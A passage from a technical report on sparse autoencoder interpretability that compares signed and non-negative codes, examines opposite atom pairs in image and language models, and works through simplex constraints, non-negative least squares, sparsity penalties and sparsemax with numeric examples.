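| DINOv2 (images) | 0.217 | 0.235 | 0.836 | 0.862 |

Nelson and colleagues say that signed codes reduced the error on artificial data by around 30–40%, though the errors they list amount to reductions of 29% and 15%. The test favours AbsTopK because the true coefficients were drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, so about half of the non-zero ones were negative. A non-negative SAE would have needed 8,192 atoms to represent both directions of all 4,096 true atoms.

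On real activations the result reversed, and AbsTopK's error was 7–8% higher. Every non-negative code is also a signed code, so for any given dictionary, the best signed code with k non-zeros is at least as good as the best non-negative one. The extra error must therefore come from the encoder or from training.

Interference between one-sided features is a possible explanation. In the earlier pentagon of features, a single active feature of strength 1 gives projection scores of 1, 0.31 twice and −0.81 twice. With k = 2, TopK keeps 1 and 0.31, which leaves an error of length 0.31, while AbsTopK keeps 1 and −0.81, which leaves an error of length 0.81. The negative scores here don't represent active features, so a rule that ignores them does better. Training can adjust the encoder to reduce this problem, but a signed encoder has to learn to ignore negative scores that TopK discards automatically.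 If this explanation is right, many real features are one-sided.

AbsTopK produced more stable dictionaries on all four data sets. Its codes were also much more stable on Pythia-160M, where the overlap between the sets of active atoms in different runs rose from 0.40 to 0.63. On DINOv2 the overlap barely changed, from 0.519 to 0.524. One reason to expect greater stability is that near-opposite atoms violate the usual conditions under which a sparse code is unique. But stability is at most a necessary condition for having found the model's own features, because a method can return the same wrong features every time.

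The two groups also disagree about spurious correlation removal, where Nelson and colleagues measured 0.381 for TopK and 0.330 for AbsTopK. They suggest that the test may favour TopK because the test sets coefficients to zero, and zero clearly means "absent" only in a non-negative code. But Zhu and colleagues also removed atoms in this test and found that AbsTopK did better. The two studies used different models, sparsity levels and training procedures, and no experiment has yet isolated which of these differences matter.

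### Opposite atoms in an image model

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an SAE with 32,000 atoms and non-negative codes on DINOv2, an image model that Meta trained without labels. The code for each small image patch had about eight non-zero coefficients. Most pairs of atoms were weakly correlated, but a "small but significant number" pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. Examples include left and right, white shirts and black shirts, and vertical and horizontal lines.

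Fel and colleagues interpret these pairs as the two ends of signed axes. On this view, the model has one white–black axis for shirts, and the SAE needed two atoms only because it could not use a negative coefficient. Critics of non-negativity can cite the pairs as examples of the splitting they predict. Fel and colleagues go on to suggest that concepts may be regions rather than directions.

A defender can reply that white shirts and black shirts are separate features that exclude each other. Most image patches contain no shirt, and "no shirt" is different from "grey shirt", but both would be at zero on a single white–black axis. Vertical and horizontal lines raise the same difficulty. A patch of a window grille contains both and a patch of clear sky contains neither, but if the two features have exactly opposite directions in activation space, equal amounts of each cancel and both patches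 are at zero on that axis.

This loss of information may do little harm if the two features are rarely present together. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the features were independent and had no meaning, yet training still placed some of them in opposite pairs, which saved space. Opposite directions are therefore not sufficient evidence of opposite meanings.

The training objective can create pairs as well. Dorrell solved the case in which all the data lie along one line, where the best non-negative dictionary never needs more than two atoms. It needs one if more than half of the data are at the minimum, and otherwise two that point in opposite directions. The l1 term penalizes the distance between each data point and the offset b, so the best b is the median, the point with the smallest average distance to the data. In the first case, the median is at the minimum and the rest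 of the data lie on one side of it. In the second, there are data on both sides.

The number of words since the last full stop can't be negative, so it looks like a one-sided quantity, but it is rarely at its minimum. A network that represented it along a straight line would probably give rise to two opposite atoms, one for early in the sentence and one for late. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that pairs are most common among atoms active on many tokens. When they removed these atoms' directions from the activations and trained a new SAE, it learned almost no frequently active atoms, so the frequently varying quantities belong to the model. The SAE may still be what splits each quantity into two. Dorrell notes that the pairs disappear when the code can be signed.

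### How to tell an axis from two exclusive features

Measuring the angle between two opposite directions cannot settle whether they represent one feature or two. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model with known features, two of which had a cosine similarity of −0.9998. A single SAE atom matched both almost perfectly when sign was ignored, but it was active on every example of one feature and on none of the other. In two SAEs, five such pairs accounted for every feature whose matching atom had no causal effect.

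A better test would start from an activation in which neither feature is present, add td for a range of positive and negative values of t, and record how the rest of the network responds. If the line along d is a single gender axis, the model's preference for "he" over "she" should either rise steadily or fall steadily as t increases across the whole range. If the line carries two separate features, one behaviour should change only for positive t and a different one only for negative t. The values of t have to reach about the size of the coefficients that occur naturally, because almost any smooth response looks like a straight line over a short enough distance.

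In one of two similar experiments, Wieciech and colleagues had judges look for a nameable opposition between the two sides of signed atoms and between near-opposite pairs of non-negative atoms. The judges, who did not know which SAE an atom came from, rarely found one in either case. One of the more clearly two-sided atoms was active on the name of the education group Parent Revolution in one direction and on media owned by Rupert Murdoch in the other. The results count against the idea that non-negativity mostly splits natural opposites such as male and female, and suggest that many signed atoms hold two features.

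Signed codes did better in the other experiment. Changing the sign of a signed atom reversed its effect on the model's behaviour, whereas two nearly opposite atoms from a non-negative code did not have opposite effects. A signed atom is therefore a more convenient control, even if its two directions have no obvious names.

Sun and colleagues found lines that fit neither description. In Gemma-2-2B, one pair of opposite atoms distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers steered the model towards each atom in turn and asked a second language model which atom's examples the resulting text resembled. For the eleven pairs that responded best, the answer was unclear in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53–80% when they came from other texts. The model may use these lines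 to track which of two topics is current. If so, their ends are opposed within each text but have no fixed meaning across texts.

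## How the simplex relates to the positive orthant

The positive orthant, the set of codes without negative coefficients, places no limit on their total. The simplex is the slice of it in which the total is one. For a dictionary of m atoms, it is the set of codes z with

z₁ ≥ 0, …, zₘ ≥ 0 and z₁ + … + zₘ = 1.

For two atoms, the simplex is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). For three it is a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and for four it is a tetrahedron. With m atoms, the simplex has m − 1 dimensions, because the coefficients sum to 1 and the last one therefore follows from the others.

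Each corner, or *vertex*, of the simplex is a code that uses a single atom. An *edge* joins two vertices and contains the codes that use only those two atoms. More generally, every group of atoms has a *face*, a smaller simplex containing the codes that use only atoms in that group. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Projecting Assumptions* that a simplex code can therefore have any number of non-zero coefficients from one to m.

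### Amounts and shares

A coefficient in the orthant is an amount, while a coefficient in the simplex is a share of a whole. Suppose an activation consists of one unit of atom a, and the network then adds one unit of atom b. The orthant code changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1). The simplex code changes from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), so the coefficient of a halves even though the amount of a is unchanged. The simplex also has no all-zero code, so an activation that contains none of the features must still be represented as a mixture of atoms.

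Shares are a natural way to describe how a known whole divides. *Methods for Sparse and Low-Rank Recovery under Simplex Constraints* (Li, Rangapuram and Slawski, 2016) lists several such cases, including the chemicals in a sample, the materials visible in one pixel of an aerial image, and the assets in a portfolio. An activation is less clearly a whole in this sense. Shares suit competing alternatives, such as the days of the week, but if a text can be both French and sarcastic, neither property should take weight from the other, and amounts seem the better description.

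The simplex constraint also changes what the atoms mean. In the orthant, a coefficient can compensate for the length of its atom, so only the atom's direction matters. On the simplex, the coefficients must sum to one, which prevents this, so the atom's length matters too. Bhalla and colleagues describe concepts as directions in the first case and as points in the second. With simplex codes, a reconstruction is a weighted average of the atoms, so it lies between them.

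### The simplex of codes and the polytope of activations

The simplex is a set of codes. Multiplying those codes by the dictionary gives the convex hull of the atoms, which is a set of activations and need not be a simplex.

The convex hull of the atoms is a simplex if the atoms are *affinely independent*, meaning that none lies in the flat (the line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent) through the others. Every point of the hull then has exactly one simplex code, whose entries are the point's *barycentric coordinates*. They are named after the barycentre, or centre of mass, because weights equal to the coordinates, placed at the vertices, balance at that point. The atoms of the running example, a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.707, 0.707), are affinely independent. The activation (0.6, 0.5) lies in their triangle and has the coordinates (0.43, 0.33, 0.24). It has infinitely many non-negative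 codes, but only this one has entries that sum to 1.

A d-dimensional space can contain at most d + 1 affinely independent points. With more atoms, the hull is a general *polytope*, a flat-sided shape with any number of corners, and a point inside it can have many codes. For example, the centre of a square is an equal mix of either pair of opposite corners. For the dictionary of 131,072 atoms mentioned earlier, requiring the exact codes to sum to one typically removes only one of their 126,976 free parameters. Some atoms may also lie inside the hull, in which case they are vertices of the simplex of codes but not corners of the polytope of activations.

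This distinction is relevant to a proposal from an AI safety forum to build networks out of simplex-constrained parts, instead of decomposing ordinary networks after training. The argument is that interpretation needs reference points. An unbounded number has none, and neither does the surface of a ball, which looks the same everywhere. A simplex has vertices, where one component is fully on and all the others are off, so one can describe any other point by the vertices it is close to.

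A vertex shows which component is active but not what it means, and the axes of the orthant already identify single components in the same way. The argument is also about codes, and very different codes can produce almost the same activation if the atoms are close together or lie inside the hull. According to the proposal, early attempts were difficult to put into practice.

### Converting one constraint into the other

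Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, define the cone and the convex hull by the same formula, except that the coefficients of the hull must sum to one. (They apply the simplex constraint to the atoms, making each a weighted average of data points, and not to the codes.) An extra coordinate can enforce this one difference. Append a 1 to the activation and to every atom, and look for non-negative coefficients with

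(x, 1) = z₁(d₁, 1) + … + zₘ(dₘ, 1).

The original entries require x = Dz, and the new entry requires 1 = z₁ + … + zₘ. So x lies in the convex hull of the atoms exactly when (x, 1) lies in the cone of the extended atoms. In the example,

(0.6, 0.5, 1) = 0.43 (1, 0, 1) + 0.33 (0, 1, 1) + 0.24 (0.707, 0.707, 1).

An algorithm for non-negative codes can therefore compute simplex codes. If no exact code exists, the algorithm balances the error in the coefficients' sum against the error in reconstructing the activation. Appending a large number M instead of 1 adds M²(1 − Σzᵢ)² to the squared error, which pushes the sum closer to one as M grows.

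To go from the orthant to the simplex, one can put a limit s on the total. Jaggi (2013), in *An Equivalence between the Lasso and Support Vector Machines*, calls the set of non-negative codes with a total of at most one the filled simplex. For a general limit s, let z₀ = s − Σzᵢ be the unused part of the total, and give it to an additional atom at the origin, which contributes nothing. Then

Dz = (z₀/s) 0 + (z₁/s) (s d₁) + … + (zₘ/s) (s dₘ),

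and the coefficients in brackets are non-negative and sum to one. The non-negative codes with a total of at most s are thus a simplex over the origin and the atoms scaled up by s. With s = 3, the code (1, 0, 1.41) for x = (2, 1) becomes a share of 0.33 for 3a, 0.47 for 3c and 0.20 for the origin.

Any finite collection of codes from a ReLU autoencoder has a largest total, so one can choose an s at least that large and rewrite them as simplex codes. Since Σzᵢ = s − z₀, where z₀ is the weight on the origin, applying an l1 penalty is the same as rewarding weight on the origin. Li and colleagues stress that without an atom at the origin, every simplex code has an l1 norm of one, so the penalty has no effect.

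Every signed code whose l1 norm is at most one also has a simplex code over the doubled dictionary. These signed codes form the *l1 ball*. Each splits, as before, into non-negative coefficients for the atoms and their opposites. If the coefficients sum to less than one, one can divide the remainder equally between any atom and its opposite, where it cancels. For example, the signed code (0.5, −0.2) over a and b leaves a remainder of 0.3. Over a, b, −a and −b, it can become (0.65, 0, 0.15, 0.2) or (0.5, 0.15, 0, 0.35), among others. Jaggi notes that the correspondence is not one-to-one. For two atoms, the simplex is a tetrahedron and the l1 ball is a square, so converting simplex codes back to signed codes flattens the tetrahedron onto the square.

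### When non-negative codes already have a fixed total

The conversions above add a coordinate or new atoms. For some dictionaries neither is necessary, because the non-negative codes for an activation already lie on a simplex. Suppose there is a vector w whose inner product with every atom is positive, and write mᵢ = w·dᵢ. Taking the inner product of w with both sides of x = Dz gives

m₁z₁ + … + mₘzₘ = w·x.

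The weighted total Σᵢ mᵢzᵢ equals w·x, which depends only on the activation x, so it is the same for every exact code of x. If x is not zero, dividing each mᵢzᵢ by w·x gives shares that sum to one.

In the running example, w = (1, 1) has inner products of 1, 1 and 1.41 with a, b and c, and w·x is 3 for x = (2, 1). The table shows this for the three non-negative codes from the start of the report.

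| code for (2, 1) | weighted total | shares |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 | (0.67, 0.33, 0) |
| (1.29, 0.29, 1) | 1.29 + 0.29 + 1.41 = 3 | (0.43, 0.10, 0.47) |
| (1, 0, 1.41) | 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 | (0.33, 0, 0.67) |

With the total fixed, the activation still has many codes, but their coefficients are bounded. If w has length 1 and every mᵢ is at least τ, the unweighted sum Σzᵢ is at most ‖x‖/τ.

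Slawski and Hein (2012) show in *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models* that, for atoms of length 1, the largest possible τ is the distance from the origin to the convex hull of the atoms. In the example this distance is 0.71, so the total can be at most 3.16, and the largest total that occurs is 3. For m perpendicular atoms the distance is only 1/√m. With 4,096 of them it is 1/64, so the total can reach 64 times the length of the activation.

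*A Sparse and Non-Negative Solution of Ax=b is Necessarily Unique* (Elad, Zibulevsky and Bruckstein, 2008) requires that w exist for its result on sparse codes. *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (Wang, Xu and Tang, 2010) proves that w exists exactly when the origin lies outside the convex hull of the atoms. In that case, a plane separates the origin from the hull, and w is perpendicular to that plane. If the origin lies inside the hull, some shares λ satisfy Dλ = 0. Adding any positive multiple of λ to a code then leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the coefficients have no upper limit. For example, the atoms a, b and −c satisfy a + b + 1.41(−c) = 0, so the code (3, 0, 1.41) for the activation (2, −1) can grow to (4, 1, 2.83) and beyond.

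Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) always meets the condition. Its atoms have no negative entries, so w = (1, …, 1) works for any dictionary without an all-zero atom, and the weighted total is the sum of the activation's entries. If the data vectors and atoms are each rescaled so that their entries sum to one, every exact NMF code is a simplex code.

Sparse autoencoders probably fail the condition in most cases. The condition requires a vector w that has a positive inner product with every atom, and no such w exists if the origin lies inside the atoms' convex hull. For atoms in random directions, Wang and colleagues give the probability that the origin lies inside the hull as 1/4 for three atoms in a plane, and it approaches one in high dimensions if there are more than twice as many atoms as dimensions. Trained atoms are not random, but trained dictionaries contain pairs of atoms that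 point in nearly opposite directions, and no w can have a positive inner product with both an atom and its exact opposite.

### What happens to magnitude

A simplex code cannot grow with the activation, so it cannot directly represent magnitude. The closest point to (2, 1) in the triangle of a, b and c is the earlier point (0.79, 0.50), with shares of 0.29 for a and 0.71 for c. It is 1.31 away from the activation, which is more than half the activation's length.

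The shares do not even preserve the direction. The activations in the next table all point the same way and differ only in length.

| activation | nearest point of the triangle | shares of a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| (0.67, 0.33) | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.67, 0.33, 0) |
| (0.83, 0.41) | (0.83, 0.41) | (0.41, 0, 0.59) |
| (2, 1) | (0.79, 0.50) | (0.29, 0, 0.71) |
| (4, 2) | (0.73, 0.65) | (0.09, 0, 0.91) |
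| (20, 10) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0, 1) |

As the activation grows, the weight moves to the atom whose inner product with the activation is largest, here c. Someone who read the shares as the activation's composition would conclude that its content had changed completely.

Longer atoms can prevent this. The triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) contains (2, 1) as a mix of the corners with shares of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. In d dimensions, d + 1 atoms that are far enough out can enclose any finite set of activations. Every activation in the set then has an exact code, but atoms so far from the data are hard to interpret as typical examples.

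Results on a language model are consistent with the simplex constraint making reconstruction worse. Bhalla and colleagues trained SpaDE, an autoencoder designed by Hindupur and colleagues whose codes lie on the simplex, on activations of Llama-3.1-8B. It explained about 62% of the variance, compared with 84–96% for autoencoders with ordinary non-negative codes. But SpaDE also computes its codes differently, from an activation's distances to a set of learned points, which could explain some or all of the gap.

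### What happens when the origin moves

In return, simplex codes do not depend on the location of the origin. If one adds the same vector v to the activation and to every atom, then

Σ zᵢ(dᵢ + v) = Dz + v Σ zᵢ = Dz + v,

because the coefficients sum to one. The same code rebuilds the moved activation. Jaggi uses this to move the target x itself to the origin. Finding the best simplex code then means finding the point of a convex hull closest to the origin, which is also the problem one solves to train a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of data by the widest possible margin.

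Orthant codes lack this property. Adding (1, 1) to every vector in the running example turns x into (3, 2), a into (2, 1) and b into (1, 2). The code over a and b changes from (2, 1) to (1.33, 0.33), so it now has four times as much of a as of b instead of twice as much.

This matters because the origin of activation space can be arbitrary. If the next step in a network multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector, then shifting all activations by v and adjusting the constant to compensate leaves the network's function unchanged, but it changes the amounts in an orthant code. The origin does have a role in the many language models that rescale activations by their size before the next step. An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns the offset b, which serves as its origin, and its coefficients are amounts relative to b. In a simplex-coded autoencoder the offset is redundant,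 since adding b to every atom has the same effect.

### Centering, normalizing and a scale factor

Researchers often prepare activations before decomposing them, or add a term to the model, and these steps affect the two constraints differently.

*Centering* subtracts the average activation from every activation. This doesn't affect simplex codes if the atoms can shift by the same amount. For orthant codes it changes the problem, and it rules out the fixed weighted total described above. If every centered activation had an exact code and w had a positive inner product with every atom, w·x would never be negative. But w·x averages zero over centered data, so it would be zero for every activation, which is possible only if all the codes are zero.

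*Normalizing* divides each activation by its length, which removes magnitude before the decomposition. The activation (2, 1) becomes (0.89, 0.45), which is still 0.07 outside the triangle. A small error of this kind is unavoidable with atoms of length 1, because a mixture of different atoms is always shorter than 1. If a suitable w exists, dividing each activation by w·x and each atom by its mᵢ avoids the error. Both methods make the result depend on the origin again, because moving the origin changes lengths and inner products. Bhalla and colleagues divided all activations by their average length, which only changes the unit of measurement, so the code must still represent differences in magnitude.

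A *separate scale factor* s ≥ 0 preserves the magnitude in x ≈ sDz, where z is on the simplex. The products szᵢ can be any non-negative numbers, so this is the positive orthant in different notation. For example, the code (2, 1, 0) becomes s = 3 with shares of 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The notation can still be useful because it separates an activation's strength from its composition. However, moving the origin now adds sv to the reconstruction instead of v, so the code now depends on the origin.

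Computing the shares after the fit can also give different results from imposing the simplex during it. For (2, 1), the non-negative code with the smallest total is (1, 0, 1.41). Dividing by its total gives 0.41 for a and 0.59 for c, while the direct simplex fit gives 0.29 and 0.71. Li and colleagues found that, on problems whose true coefficients summed to one, fitting with an l1 penalty and then dividing by the total produced considerably larger errors than imposing the constraint from the start.

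## Why the constraints set coefficients to zero

Every code on the boundary of the positive orthant or the simplex has at least one coefficient of zero. A constrained fit often ends on the boundary because the error would keep falling if some coefficient could become negative. The number of zeros depends on where the activation lies relative to the atoms. For large overcomplete dictionaries, non-negativity alone usually produces too few zeros.

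### Non-negative least squares

Keep the dictionary fixed and look for the best non-negative code for one activation:

minimise ‖x − Dz‖² subject to z ≥ 0.

This problem is called *non-negative least squares*. Let r = x − Dz be the residual, the part of the activation that the code leaves unexplained. Raising the coefficient zᵢ slightly changes the error at a rate of −2dᵢ·r, so it helps if atom dᵢ points partly along the residual and hurts if it points away. Slawski and Hein state the resulting conditions for a best code:

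- if zᵢ > 0, then dᵢ·r = 0;
- if zᵢ = 0, then dᵢ·r ≤ 0.

At the optimum, neither raising nor lowering a positive coefficient can reduce the loss. A coefficient of zero can only be raised, because the constraint rules out negative values, so it stays at zero even if lowering it would reduce the loss.

For the activation (2, −1) and the atoms a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.707, 0.707), the best non-negative code is (2, 0, 0), which reconstructs (2, 0) and leaves the residual (0, −1). The inner products of a, b and c with this residual are 0, −1 and −0.71. Because the values for b and c are negative, a small negative amount of either atom would reduce the error. An unconstrained fit can use the exact code (2, −1, 0), but the non-negativity constraint keeps the coefficients of b and c at zero.

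If the atoms are perpendicular and have length 1, the coefficients don't affect one another, and each is zᵢ = max(dᵢ·x, 0), a ReLU applied to the dot product of the atom and the activation. If the activation is pure noise, symmetric around zero, each coefficient has an even chance of being zero, so on average half the atoms are used even though there is nothing to represent.

### Activations outside the cone

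When the activation lies outside the cone of the atoms, the residual is nonzero. Every atom in use is perpendicular to the residual, so these atoms lie in a (d − 1)-dimensional plane through the origin. The remaining atoms lie in the same plane or on the opposite side of it from the activation. The plane therefore touches the cone along a face, and the reconstruction is the point of that face closest to the activation. For (2, −1), the face is the ray through a.

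A flat of d − 1 dimensions can contain at most d − 1 linearly independent atoms. Slawski and Hein prove that if every set of d atoms in the dictionary is linearly independent, then at most d − 1 coefficients can be non-zero and the code is unique. The other coefficients are exactly zero without any penalty.

This bound guarantees little sparsity at realistic sizes. With 131,072 atoms and activations of 4,096 entries, up to 4,095 coefficients could be non-zero. That is 3% of the dictionary, whereas sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often use fewer than a hundred atoms per token. The bound also applies only to activations outside the cone, and the cone of such a large dictionary may well contain every activation.

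### Activations inside the cone

When an activation lies inside the cone, the best residual is zero, so every exact non-negative code satisfies the optimality conditions, however many atoms it uses. For example, the activation (2, 1) has the exact codes (2 − t/√2, 1 − t/√2, t), which are non-negative for t from 0 to √2. When t is strictly between these limits, the code uses all three atoms, even though the activation has only two dimensions.

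Carathéodory's theorem guarantees that any point in the cone generated by a set of atoms in d dimensions has an exact non-negative code that uses at most d of them. Suppose that an exact code uses more than d atoms. These atoms are linearly dependent, so some combination of them, with coefficients λ that include at least one negative value, adds up to zero. Adding a positive multiple of λ to the code doesn't change the reconstruction, so we can increase the multiple until one of the code's coefficients reaches zero. Repeating this removes atoms until at most d remain.

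In the example, a/√2 + b/√2 − c = 0. Starting from the code (1.29, 0.29, 1), we can trade a and b for c until b's coefficient reaches zero, which gives (1, 0, 1.41), or trade c for a and b until c's coefficient reaches zero, which gives (2, 1, 0). Both codes use two atoms, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. It also doesn't guarantee that an algorithm for non-negative least squares will find a code of this kind.

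In the example, an l1 penalty selects the code (1, 0, 1.41), because the sum of the coefficients is 3 − 0.41t, which falls from 3 at t = 0 to 2.41 at t = √2. The same reasoning applies to any dictionary. The exact non-negative codes form a flat-sided set, and the sum of the coefficients changes at a constant rate along any straight line, so it reaches its minimum at a corner of that set. A corner has at most d non-zero coefficients, because with more than d, one could move in both directions along some λ and stay in the set.

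In practice the penalty also allows some reconstruction error. With the objective ‖x − Dz‖² + λΣzᵢ, where λ is again the penalty strength, the optimality conditions become dᵢ·r = λ/2 for atoms in use and dᵢ·r ≤ λ/2 for the others. An atom whose inner product with the residual is below λ/2 therefore has a coefficient of zero. For (2, 1) and λ = 0.2, the best code is (0.94, 0, 1.36), with residual (0.10, 0.04). Atom b has an inner product of 0.04 with this residual, which would be enough to bring it into the code without a penalty but is below the required 0.1. A larger λ raises this threshold, which is how an l1 penalty can produce codes with far fewer than d atoms.

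### When non-negativity needs no penalty

For some dictionaries, non-negative least squares behaves as if it already had an l1 penalty. Slawski and Hein call them self-regularizing. The condition is that τ, the distance from the origin to the convex hull of the atoms, stays well above zero as the dictionary grows. With the unit vector w from the previous section, for which every mᵢ = w·dᵢ is at least τ, the error splits into a part perpendicular to w and a part along it:

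‖x − Dz‖² = ‖(x − Dz)⊥‖² + (w·x − Σmᵢzᵢ)².

Suppose x is only noise and w·x is close to zero. The last term is then about (Σmᵢzᵢ)², which is at least τ²(Σzᵢ)². This penalty on the square of the l1 norm comes from the dictionary. If coefficients could be negative, contributions along w could cancel and the penalty would disappear.

Slawski and Hein then consider activations that are a combination of s atoms plus noise. If the dictionary is self-regularizing and small groups of atoms are not too close to linearly dependent, the average squared reconstruction error per entry is at most proportional to s log(m)/d. An l1 penalty gives the same rate with better constants. Unlike an l1 penalty, non-negative least squares has no λ to tune and does not shrink the coefficients. However, it usually leaves small positive coefficients on unneeded atoms, so Slawski and Hein add a step that sets small coefficients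 to zero. An l1 penalty can find exactly the right atoms without this step, but only under stricter conditions on how the atoms overlap.

Overlap between atoms helps here, although it usually makes codes harder to recover. If every pair of atoms has an inner product of at least ρ > 0, then τ² is at least ρ however many atoms there are, whereas for perpendicular atoms it shrinks towards zero as atoms are added. Slawski and Hein worked out how many coefficients are non-zero when all pairs have the same inner product ρ and the true coefficients are large enough to detect. At ρ = 0, noise gives a positive coefficient to about half of the unneeded atoms. That number falls as ρ grows, because a few atoms absorb the noise in the direction that all the atoms share, and the residual then points away from most of the others.

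Data without negative entries, such as pixel brightness and word counts, suit this condition because atoms with non-negative entries tend to overlap. Centering can remove this overlap. For example, if atoms have entries that are 0 or 1 with equal probability, two of them rescaled to length 1 have an inner product of about 0.5. Subtracting ½ from every entry before rescaling makes the entries ±½, and the inner products are then zero on average. If a dictionary of these centered atoms is large enough, the origin almost certainly lies inside their convex hull, as it does for atoms in random directions, so τ is zero.

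Centered activations create the same problem for a learned dictionary. As noted earlier, they cannot all have exact codes if some unit vector w has a positive inner product with every atom. Approximate codes would not help much, because every activation x with negative w·x would have an error of at least |w·x|. A dictionary that reconstructs centered data well therefore has no such w and fails the condition. An SAE could in principle meet the condition by learning an offset at the edge of the data, but an l1 penalty favours an offset near typical activations. This is a good reason for SAEs to combine non-negativity with a penalty or TopK.

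### The l1 penalty on the simplex

The simplex constraint also fixes the sum of the weights, so one atom can gain weight only if another loses it. Moving a little weight from atom j to atom i changes the error at a rate of −2(dᵢ − dⱼ)·r. So at the optimum, all atoms in use must have the same inner product μ with the residual, and no unused atom may have a larger one.

The closest simplex code to (2, 1), with shares of 0.29 for a and 0.71 for c, leaves the residual (1.21, 0.50). Atoms a and c both have an inner product of 1.21 with this residual, and b has 0.50. In the orthant, any positive inner product would be enough for b to enter the code. On the simplex, the coefficients must sum to one, so any weight on b would have to come from a or c, which reduce the error more per unit of weight.

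These conditions match those for an l1 penalty, with μ in place of λ/2. However, the activation and the dictionary determine μ, so a researcher cannot raise it to get more zeros. If the activation lies inside the convex hull of the atoms, the residual and μ are both zero, and the code may again use many atoms. Carathéodory's theorem guarantees that an exact code with at most d + 1 atoms exists. This is one more than for a cone because the constraint on the sum adds an equation.

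Adding an l1 penalty does not make simplex codes sparser, because their coefficients are non-negative and sum to one, so the penalty is the same for every code. For example, if four atoms are the corners of a square, numbered in order around it, the exact codes for its centre are (t, ½ − t, t, ½ − t) for t from 0 to ½. The codes at t = 0 and t = ½ use two atoms and all the others use four, but they all have the same penalty.

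Li and colleagues show that no convex penalty can favour sparsity on the simplex. Such a penalty should be lower at the vertices, where one atom has all the weight, than at the centre, where all atoms share it equally. But the centre is the average of the vertices, so a convex function's value there is never more than the average of its values at the vertices. The penalty must therefore be non-convex, which generally makes it harder to find the best code.

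### Penalties that favour unequal shares

One can still lower the number of atoms in use by favouring unequal shares. Pilanci, El Ghaoui and Chandrasekaran, in *Recovery of Sparse Probability Measures via Convex Programming*, penalise 1/max zᵢ, the reciprocal of the largest share. The sum of the shares is at most the number of non-zero shares times the largest one, so this penalty never exceeds the l0 count. Li and colleagues propose 1/‖z‖² instead, where ‖z‖² is the sum of the squared shares. It lies between the other two measures:

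1/max zᵢ ≤ 1/‖z‖² ≤ ‖z‖₀.

| simplex code | 1/max zᵢ | 1/‖z‖² | l0 count |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.43 | 1.92 | 4 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The three measures agree when all the non-zero shares are equal. Otherwise, the two penalties give less weight to small shares than the l0 count does. For the centre of the square, both penalties are lowest for the two-atom codes, but they don't determine which of those codes to use.

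Pilanci and colleagues use a non-convex penalty, but they can still minimise it exactly by solving m convex problems, one for each atom. The problem for atom i uses the convex penalty 1/zᵢ, and they keep the best of the m solutions. They tested this method on sparse codes over 50 atoms, using random measurements in place of an activation. With five or more measurements, it almost always recovered the true code. Dropping the sum constraint, minimising the l1 norm and then rescaling the result was unreliable even for codes with two non-zero shares. However, for a dictionary of 131,072 atoms, Pilanci and colleagues' method would have to solve 131,072 convex problems for every activation.

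Li and colleagues prefer to subtract λ‖z‖² from the objective, which rewards unequal shares in much the same way. At each step they replace this term with its tangent at the current code and solve the resulting convex problem. The tangent rewards each atom in proportion to its current share, so large shares tend to grow at the expense of small ones. The objective falls at every step until the procedure converges, though not necessarily to the best code. They also consider a simpler method, fitting with the simplex constraint alone and then setting small shares to zero. Under a condition on the overlap between atoms, the constraint alone already gives estimation errors of the order known for l1 methods, so the extra steps are mainly needed to get exact zeros.

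*Efficient sparse probability measures recovery via Bregman gradient* (Pan and Yan, 2024) penalises the l0 count directly. Its algorithm multiplies each share by a positive factor and rescales the shares to sum to one. As in the multiplicative updates for non-negative matrix factorization, a positive share can approach zero but never reach it. After each step, the algorithm therefore keeps shares from largest to smallest until the next one is too small relative to the total already kept, and sets the rest to zero. A stronger penalty makes it keep fewer shares. A dropped atom cannot return, so Pan and Yan first run an accurate fit without the penalty.

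### Sparsemax

All of these methods search for a code separately for each activation. A neural network needs a formula that turns a list of scores into a simplex code. The usual choice is *softmax*, which replaces each score vᵢ with exp(vᵢ) and divides by the total. An exponential is never zero, so softmax gives every atom a positive share. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, propose *sparsemax* as an alternative for classifiers and for attention, the mechanism with which a language model weighs earlier tokens. Sparsemax returns the point p of the simplex closest to the score vector v:

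minimise ‖p − v‖² subject to p ≥ 0 and Σpᵢ = 1.

This is the simplex fit from above with v as the activation and one perpendicular atom of length 1 for each entry, so the same conditions apply. The residual vᵢ − pᵢ must have a common value τ for all entries in use, and unused entries must have scores of at most τ. (This τ is a threshold and has nothing to do with the distance of the same name.) Therefore

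pᵢ = max(vᵢ − τ, 0), with τ chosen so that the pᵢ sum to one.

If we knew that the k largest scores were in use, the sum would give τ = (v₁ + … + vₖ − 1)/k, with the scores sorted from largest to smallest. To find k, we compute this candidate for each k and take the largest k whose own score vₖ is above its candidate. For the scores v = (1.2, 0.9, 0.2, −0.5), the calculation is:

| k | sum of the k largest scores | candidate τ | kth score | above τ? |
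|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 1.2 | yes |
| 2 | 2.1 | 0.55 | 0.9 | yes |
| 3 | 2.3 | 0.43 | 0.2 | no |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.20 | −0.5 | no |

With k = 2 and τ = 0.55, the output is (0.65, 0.35, 0, 0). Sorting takes most of the computation time, and faster algorithms avoid a full sort.

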